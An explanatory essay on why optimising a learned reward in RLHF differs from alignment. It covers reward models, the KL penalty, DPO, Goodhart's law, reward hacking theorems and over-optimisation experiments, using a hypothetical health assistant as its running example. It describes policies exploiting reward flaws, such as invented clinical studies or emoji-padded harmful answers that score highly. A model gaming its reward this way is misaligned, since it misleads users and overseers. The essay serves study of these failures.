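# Why optimising a learned reward is not the same as alignment, and why that calls for independent release evaluation

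## What is a learned reward, and what does it stand in for?

A learned reward, or reward model, is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers of large language models fit this program to judgements, usually choices between two responses to the same prompt, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use some version of it to train chat assistants.

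The need for a learned reward starts with the base model, which has learned only to continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences. Example conversations are enough to teach a model to answer. Teaching it to answer well is harder, because nobody can write down a formula for a clear and accurate answer in the right tone. But people can compare two answers, and Lambert says a core reason the method works is that picking the better one is far easier than writing a good one.

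A hypothetical company is building an assistant that answers health questions from the public. Its developers want people to understand their situation and act sensibly on it, which sometimes means seeing a doctor. To train the assistant, the company hires raters, most of them without medical training. A rater sees a question and two answers and has two minutes to pick the better answer. The rater never meets the person who asked and never learns what happened next.

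### How preference training works

Before using a reward, developers fine-tune the base model on example conversations to teach it to answer questions. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, Lambert puts this stage at about 10,000 examples. OpenAI then used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for reinforcement learning, and is also called the reference model. It is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

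Developers use that randomness to sample two responses to a prompt, and a rater chooses between them. In early work at Anthropic, raters could use an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred one response, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred, so "slightly better" and "vastly better" counted the same. The choice is also purely relative, so the rater still picks one of the two health answers even if both are wrong.

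The next step is to fit the reward. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The predicted probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

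Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly between two responses. A gap of 1 predicts that they prefer the higher-scored response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the comparisons. The loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and about 1.31, with a larger correction, when it scores the chosen response 1 point below.

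The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero and no threshold above which an answer is true or safe. A score of 7 means the answer would probably be preferred to another answer to the same question that scores 6.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. Without some restraint this goes wrong. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that language models which undergo this training with no penalty for moving away from the starting model often end up producing nonsense. Developers therefore subtract such a penalty and look for the policy π that maximises

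$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that the new policy produces, where each difference is the log of how many times likelier a response has become. If the reference model gave a certain answer 1% of the time and the new policy gives it 50% of the time, the log of that fifty-fold increase is about 3.9, and with β at 0.1 the penalty takes about 0.4 off the answer's score. The penalty is largest for responses that the reference model would almost never have given. Lambert reports in the September 2026 edition of the book that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty.

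This objective has an exact solution, and the solution makes plain what β controls:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scored one 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. A reward gap that represents a 73–27 split among raters can therefore produce a policy that almost never gives the less popular answer. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes the policy towards higher-scored answers, and researchers often measure it by the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

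Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the reward, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The system draws n responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling starts the same way but then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses. Best-of-n is a convenient baseline in experiments because increasing n increases the optimisation pressure, and researchers can compute a KL divergence for it too. It stays much closer to the starting model than reinforcement learning typically does.

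### Other ways to supply the reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Solving the exact solution above for the reward gives β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). When this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, the Z(x) terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. The formula then predicts the raters' choices from the policy's own probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns an implicit reward. Doubts about whether the comparisons capture what people want therefore apply fully to DPO.

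AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early version, a model compares two responses using a principle from a written list. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human judgements as noisy but low in bias and AI judgements as consistent but more biased, so an AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training then aims at one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

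Rubrics break the judgement into written criteria for each prompt, and a language model applies them. One published rubric has ten items for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artifacts. The items range from a hard rule that the response include exactly five artifacts to a looser principle about language that stimulates curiosity.

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests. The resulting reward is not learned, since nobody fits it to judgements, but it is still a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what developers want. Wang and colleagues observe that a check on final answers alone gives a correct guess with invented working the same credit as a sound derivation.

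Developers in 2026 combine these methods. DeepSeek had already mixed automatic checks with reward models for general preferences in the final stage of training its reasoning model R1. In several of the newer published recipes that Lambert describes, developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Kimi K3 uses nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten, while GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before this merging step. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on AI-generated comparisons, and he regards rubrics as an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning. The balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public, but companies still tend to see human preference data as a major advantage, so two-minute human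 ratings are still in use.

### What a high score is evidence of

In a textbook reinforcement learning problem, the reward can be the goal itself. Lambert's first example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, so a thermostat that earns every point has kept the room at the right temperature. Preference training uses the same methods, but without a guarantee that the reward matches the goal. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) traced the assumptions that RLHF inherited from control theory and economics, including the assumption that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. They treat reward models as targets for optimisation and avoid calling them accurate representations of human values.

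The intended objective, the judgements and the learned reward are three different things. The intended objective is what the developers and the affected people want from the system. Nobody writes it down in full or observes it directly. For the health assistant, it is roughly that people understand their situation and act sensibly. The judgements are the choices that particular raters made, in two minutes, between the answers in front of them. The learned reward is the function the company fitted to those choices.

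Human judgements can fail to capture the objective. Casper and colleagues describe this as the difference between human benefit and human approval, since a rater can approve of an answer that does the asker no good. Learning a reward from those judgements adds a more ordinary statistical problem. The reward model must score responses that nobody rated, and it may do so by features that merely accompany good answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as a limitation of current methods, which often learn correlates of human feedback and miss its causes. If the more careful health answers happened to have neat headings, the company's reward model may have learned to score answers higher for having headings.

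More comparisons usually help with the statistical problem, although Casper and colleagues point out that many different rewards can fit the same data, even when the amount of data is unlimited. The company could collect a million more comparisons of the same kind and learn a great deal about what raters pick in two minutes, but this would not reduce the difference between approval and benefit.

Suppose one of the assistant's answers outscores another by 2. If the reward model predicts well for answers of this sort, raters would choose the higher-scored one about 88 times in 100. This does not prove that the answer serves the person who asked. That conclusion requires the raters' judgements to track the intended objective and the reward to track those judgements, and the score does not show whether either holds. Similarly, a rising average score over a training run shows that the policy satisfies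 the learned reward better than before, but determining whether it has also come closer to the intended objective takes evidence from outside the reward.

The limits of learned rewards are not a reason to go back to writing rewards by hand. Casper and colleagues, in a survey mostly about the flaws of RLHF, say that it lets people communicate goals they could not specify, and that it can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with hand-written ones.

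### Four properties of learned rewards

Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it ranks responses differently from the true, unobserved objective. Four properties of learned rewards affect when this happens and what results.

A learned reward is *incomplete* when it leaves out something that the intended objective depends on. It is *inconsistent* when the judgements behind it conflict, so that no single ranking can reproduce them all. It is *non-stationary* when its accuracy changes after the fit because the policy, the people or the world has changed. It is *gameable* when a policy can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing what the developers intended. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

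These problems were already known. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a short preliminary survey, sorted them into misspecified models, ambiguous preferences and rewards that generalise badly. A fuller survey by Casper and colleagues in 2023 gathered evidence on all four properties and arranged it by the stage of training where the trouble starts: the feedback, the reward model or the policy. It also separated tractable problems, which better RLHF could address, from fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. The tractable problems included raters seeing only part of the relevant information and the shift that occurs when reward and policy train together. The fundamental ones included reward hacking and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function. Casper and colleagues called the line between the two groups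 soft, but their practical advice does not depend on where it falls. They recommended that developers add safety measures that do not fail in the same places as the reward. This advice applies especially to the tests that decide whether a model is released.

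## Why can a reward that predicts preferences well be bad to maximise?

To check a reward model, developers hold back some of the comparisons and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response that the rater chose. Those responses usually come from the starting model or something close to it, so the count measures accuracy on the kind of answer the starting model typically writes. Training then uses the reward model to search for the answers with the highest scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the search finds both. As the search widens, it also reaches answers unlike any the raters compared, on which no data has corrected the reward model's mistakes.

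Misjudging one answer in a thousand hardly changes a learned reward's accuracy, but that mistake can determine which answer scores highest in a search through thousands. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan similarly argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that optimising a proxy can break the correlation with the true reward that made the proxy look good.

### Choosing the best of n answers

The effect is easy to calculate for best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error, and the value and error are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given two random answers, this reward scores the better one higher 75% of the time.

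The expected value of an answer with score s follows from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use for the same purpose:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})} = \frac{s}{2}$$

Value and error vary equally, so on average half of a high score is value and half is error. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has a score of 2.5 and a value of about 1.2. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has a score of 4.6 and a value of 2.3. Choosing from more answers still produces a better one, even though its score is twice its value.

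Now suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its value. For the health assistant, the flaw might be a confident mention of a clinical study that raters have no time to look up. About one pair in 500 includes a flawed answer, and on those pairs the reward picks the better answer only half the time. Its overall accuracy therefore drops from 75% to 74.95%, which is about five extra mistakes on a test set of 10,000 comparisons, too few to distinguish from chance.

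The table gives the average score and true value of the winning answer. In the last column, the flaw also sets an answer's true value to 0.

| n | No flaw: score | No flaw: value | Flaw leaves value alone: score | Flaw leaves value alone: value | Flaw sets value to 0: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
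| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

A draw contains at least one flawed answer 1.6% of the time at n = 16, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. When it does, a flawed answer almost always wins. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the average score doubles while the true value falls by more than a third.

At n = 10,000 the two versions of the flaw give different results. A draw of that size contains about ten flawed answers. If the flaw does not affect value, the better of those ten still tend to score higher, so the value rises a little from its low of about 0.6 near n = 3,000. If the flaw makes every flawed answer worthless, choosing among the ten makes no difference and the value goes to zero. Both versions have the same rare, 10-point flaw, and a test on ordinary comparisons would give them the same accuracy. The harm depends on how large the rare errors get, which statisticians call the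 tail of the error, and on whether the answers with large errors tend to be bad.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms in 2018, and Gao and colleagues apply this classification to reward models.

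In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score selects for luck as well as value, as in the columns without a flaw. Under the normal model, this makes the score overestimate true value, but it can't make true value fall as the score rises. If an experiment finds such a fall, something else must be causing it.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers for which the proxy no longer tracks value as it did before. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may have learned to give longer answers higher scores. Past some point, extra length stops improving the answer, but the score keeps rising.

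*Causal* Goodhart also fits the length example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length and quality are correlated, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models were capable of it.

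### What the theorems establish

One might hope to find a proxy that cannot mislead, so that any change in the policy that raises the proxy leaves the true reward at least as high. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

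where J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards that a policy earns under each. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while making the owner worse off. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two rooms clean.

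The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but language models sample their responses at random, and the result for stochastic policies is much stricter. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies as equal. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions.

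A proxy reward can rank every response correctly and still rank policies wrongly, because a policy that chooses responses at random is scored by its average reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle response scores 0.6 on the proxy, while one that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time scores only 0.55. Under the true reward, the mixed policy is better, at 0.55 against 0.5. A proxy therefore has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between responses right, as well as their order. In a learned reward, the gaps come from how often raters prefer one response to another, which can differ from how much better that response is.

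The loss in this example is only 0.05, but a far smaller loss would still meet the definition, as would a reversal that training might never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimisation. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee but gives no estimate of the damage.

In a 2025 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and five co-authors measure the damage by regret, which Fluri explains in a post about the paper is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a set of training data safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below some limit L. They treat the data as a probability distribution over situations and responses, so the result does not depend on having too few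 samples.

Fluri and colleagues' positive result is that any data covering every possible response is safe if ε is small enough, but the required ε shrinks in proportion to the probability of the least-covered response. If there is a single prompt, its rarest response makes up one in a million of the data, and the developers will accept a regret of 0.1, the bound guarantees safety only for an average error below about 7 hundred-millionths of the reward's range. They show that this bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

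For a fixed ε, an average error below ε does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose some bad policy uses only responses that make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can overrate those responses so much that the bad policy maximises it, and still have an average error below ε. The post gives the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space are so rare in the data that the reward model could score them highly and lose almost no accuracy. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no responses, no training data can rule out this failure, because it must cover at least one of them poorly. When ε is 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

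Fluri and colleagues extend the negative result to training with the KL penalty, even though the penalty discourages rare responses. The formula for the optimal policy gives an idea of why. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer once in a billion times, β is 0.1 and all other answers score 0. If the reward model scores the harmful answer at 2.1, the optimal policy gives that answer about half the time. If the score is 2.5, it does so about 99% of the time.

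These results cover the worst case. Data counts as unsafe if even one reward model with a low error leads to a bad policy, however unlikely developers are to end up with that reward model. According to Fluri's post, deep learning usually does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and these findings are weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. The results do show that low error on the training distribution is not enough to guarantee a good policy. Assurance also requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how reward models tend to generalise or a test of the trained policy.

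### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked which kinds of error a KL penalty can control. They write the learned reward as true value plus an error, as in the example with the flaw. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

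With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an enormous reward while staying very close to the starting model. Suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t², so one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time adds at least 10 to its average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Errors above 100,000 occur in only one answer in ten billion, but giving those answers 0.01% of the time also adds at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.001. The other 99.99% of answers are unchanged, so the policy is hardly more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that with any heavy-tailed error, the gain in score can be arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the true value, if it has light tails, stays near its starting level.

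Their positive theorem needs more assumptions. If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without bound. In the table, the flaw that doesn't affect value is an independent, light-tailed error. With that flaw, value falls from 1.6 to about 0.6 before it starts to recover at n = 10,000. The theorem describes only the limit, and a developer could stop optimising at any point before it.

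It matters a great deal whether the reward's error is independent of an answer's value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every value, so the reward is unbiased, but its spread depends on the value. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a value between −1 and 1, and all other answers have no error. A score of 8 could then come from an answer with a value of 8 or from a mediocre one with a large positive error, and the mediocre one is far more likely. Even a very high score therefore probably comes from an answer whose value lies between −1 and 1.

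To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. The chat model was so unlikely to write this string that making it do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

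So heavy tails do not seem to be the main problem, at least for those two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and both models are small by the standards of 2026. The condition also requires error and value to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues expect them to be related in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

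### Over-optimisation in experiments

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true value of each answer, but human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a gold reward, a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold reward's scores.

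The proxy score kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, then levelled off and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward R followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues associate a with regressional Goodhart and b mostly with extremal Goodhart. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

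Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline milder, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping earlier and did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

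Regressional Goodhart alone cannot produce this fall. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested had light tails, so they suspect that answers with large errors also tended to be worse, as in the last column of the table.

The gold reward is itself a reward model, so these experiments measure only how far a proxy drifts from its labels. They do not measure the further gap between those labels and what people want, such as the gap between approval and benefit in the health assistant. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

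The same problem affects DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, with seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the results against summaries from the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, and the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With loose constraints, most models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Quality declined less in the largest model than in the smallest. It also declined less with IPO, one of the methods, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses.

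They also checked whether accuracy predicted quality. For DPO and one of the other methods, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response had almost no relation to the quality of the model's summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but this was because larger models were better at both, and it disappeared within each model size. GPT-4's judgement is itself a proxy, so the exact win rates should be read with some caution. Even so, a developer choosing among these models by accuracy on comparisons would have learned very little about which one wrote the best summaries.

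### How far should developers optimise?

The earlier experiments left open how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

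Both terms come from estimating the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A divergence limit of K is enough to pick the best of roughly e^K responses, which gives a gain of about σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only some fraction p of those are relevant to the current prompt. In the model behind the theorem, the comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the gain cannot exceed about σ√(2 log(2pM)), however large K is.

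Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each and formed comparisons from them. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

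For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A curve in √M accounted for 80% and a straight line in M for 57%, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. The exact form is less certain, because a curve in log M accounted for 99.0% and tests did not distinguish it from √(log M) for this proxy. √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits weakened to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

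In practice, K should grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can roughly double n. The gain is modest, because a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

The law gives a rate but no starting point, because p is unknown for a real system. It also describes a ceiling without the fall that may follow, because the ideal proxy in the theorem never misleads. The experiments tested only how the peak depends on M. They used labels from a model instead of people, and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find each peak. A developer who has only the proxy sees its score keep rising and cannot tell where the peak was.

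### Does real training push this far?

One objection to the whole argument is that training does not maximise the reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a well-known version of this objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action. A trained model need not represent the reward or have it as a goal, and a high reward that the model never received during training cannot have strengthened anything. If he is right, we may learn little about the policy that training produces from a theorem about the policy with the highest possible reward.

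This is a good reason not to infer a model's goals from its reward, but over-optimisation does not require the model to have any goals concerning reward. Gao and colleagues found it even with best-of-n, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and only selects among its outputs by score. Skalse and colleagues likewise define optimisation as a search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, without assuming that it ever reaches the maximum.

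Turner's point matters for which flaws training will reinforce. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy produces, so a flaw that never appears in the samples does no harm. But if a flaw affects one answer in 1,000, sampling one response to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would produce about 31 answers with that flaw. Each would score far above its neighbours, and training would make answers like it more common. The once-in-a-billion answer from the KL example would probably never appear at that scale. It becomes more likely to appear as developers sample more, or as the policy drifts towards answers that used to be rare.

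Another reply is that moderate optimisation usually helps, and the evidence supports this. Gold reward rose before it fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and the direct methods also improved their summaries before making them worse. A developer who stops early enough will usually have a better model than they started with.

Developers need a measure other than the learned reward to know when to stop optimising, and the average of that measure can still hide a problem. In the example where the flaw does not affect value, average value is close to its highest at n = 100, so a developer using an accurate outside test of average quality would choose roughly that setting. At n = 100, the flaw appears in 9.5% of the answers that users see, up from 0.1% in the starting model. The higher average value may be worth that increase if the flaw is an unnecessary heading, but if it is a made-up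 study that persuades someone not to see a doctor, the developer needs to know how often it appears before deciding whether to release the model.

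## What does a learned reward leave out?

The health company's raters never learn whether anyone followed the advice they approved. One answer may lead a person with chest pain to call an ambulance while another may lead them to wait until morning, and the reward reflects this difference only if raters could guess it from the text. Developers can fill some gaps in the reward once they notice them, but there are others that they can't fill by buying more comparisons.

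### Where the gaps come from

Sometimes a learned reward leaves something out because raters weren't asked to consider it. The company instructs raters to look for accuracy, clarity and a kind tone, but doesn't mention what a recommended treatment costs. Some raters will think of cost anyway, but most won't, so it has little effect on their choices or on the reward.

Raters also judge an answer before anyone acts on it, so if the company asked them whether the reader will see a doctor, they could only guess.

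A learned reward also leaves out situations that never come up in the data. If none of the comparisons involves someone on blood thinners, the reward model has to extrapolate from other people's questions. It may give a high score to an answer that recommends ibuprofen, which is fine for most people with a headache but can cause serious bleeding in someone on blood thinners.

Several rewards can also fit the same judgements. If careful answers always happened to have neat headings, a reward for care and a reward for headings would differ only once the policy wrote a careless answer with headings.

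Economists know a similar problem from contracts. People who draft a contract cannot provide for every event, because they make mistakes, some promises are hard to enforce, and working through every case takes too long. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them with AI designers, who have to translate a goal into a reward function and a learning algorithm. The analogy is imperfect because a court can settle a dispute the contract does not cover by asking what the parties would reasonably have agreed, while reinforcement learning has no such step and optimises the reward as it stands.

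### How optimisation treats an omitted attribute

Optimising a reward can improve even the attributes it omits. If clearer health answers were also better in every other respect, for example, a reward for clarity would improve everything else too. Omitted attributes may suffer when they compete with rewarded ones for the same resources, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that case.

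The model describes a state of the world, s, by L numbers, one for each attribute that a person, the principal, cares about. The principal's utility U rises with every attribute. The principal relies on an AI agent to change the world, but the agent's proxy reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. All L attributes draw on shared resources, so the state must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only assumptions about the agent's search are that it stays within the constraint and eventually maximises the proxy.

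Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on some state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

Take two attributes of a health answer. Let x be how clear and reassuring the answer is, which raters see, and let y be how well it gets the reader to act if the symptoms worsen, which they don't. True utility is x + y, while the reward is x alone. Both attributes compete for the reader's limited attention. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a constraint that makes the arithmetic easy:

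$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each additional point of an attribute doubles the attention it takes up. The best possible answer scores 3.32 on both x and y, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the starting model scores 3 on both, which uses 16 of the 20 units of attention, and training then raises x.

| x (the reward) | y (omitted) | x + y (true utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
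| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| 4.32 | −10.00 | −5.68 |

The reward rises in every row. True utility also rises while there is spare attention, but by x = 4 it has lost that gain, and then it collapses. Between the last two rows, gaining another 0.07 points of reward means losing 10 points of y.

How far utility falls depends on the lower bound on y. If y cannot go below 0, utility stops falling at 4.25, while a lower bound of −100 would let it fall to about −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows more generally that, for any level of utility, optimising the proxy eventually brings the principal down to that level or below if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy that rises with the attributes it counts, and for every way of optimising it.

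The theorem requires that, for any utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the constraint or has a utility below u. The health example meets this condition because neither x nor y can exceed 4.32, so a total of at least u requires each to be at least u − 4.32.

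The condition tends to hold when attributes bring diminishing returns or become harder to increase as they rise. It can fail when the measured attribute is always worth more than whatever it displaces. In Neth's example, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Each unit of y displaces one unit of x and is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

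Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility was the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares could not exceed 100. The best state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement brings those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to 0, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

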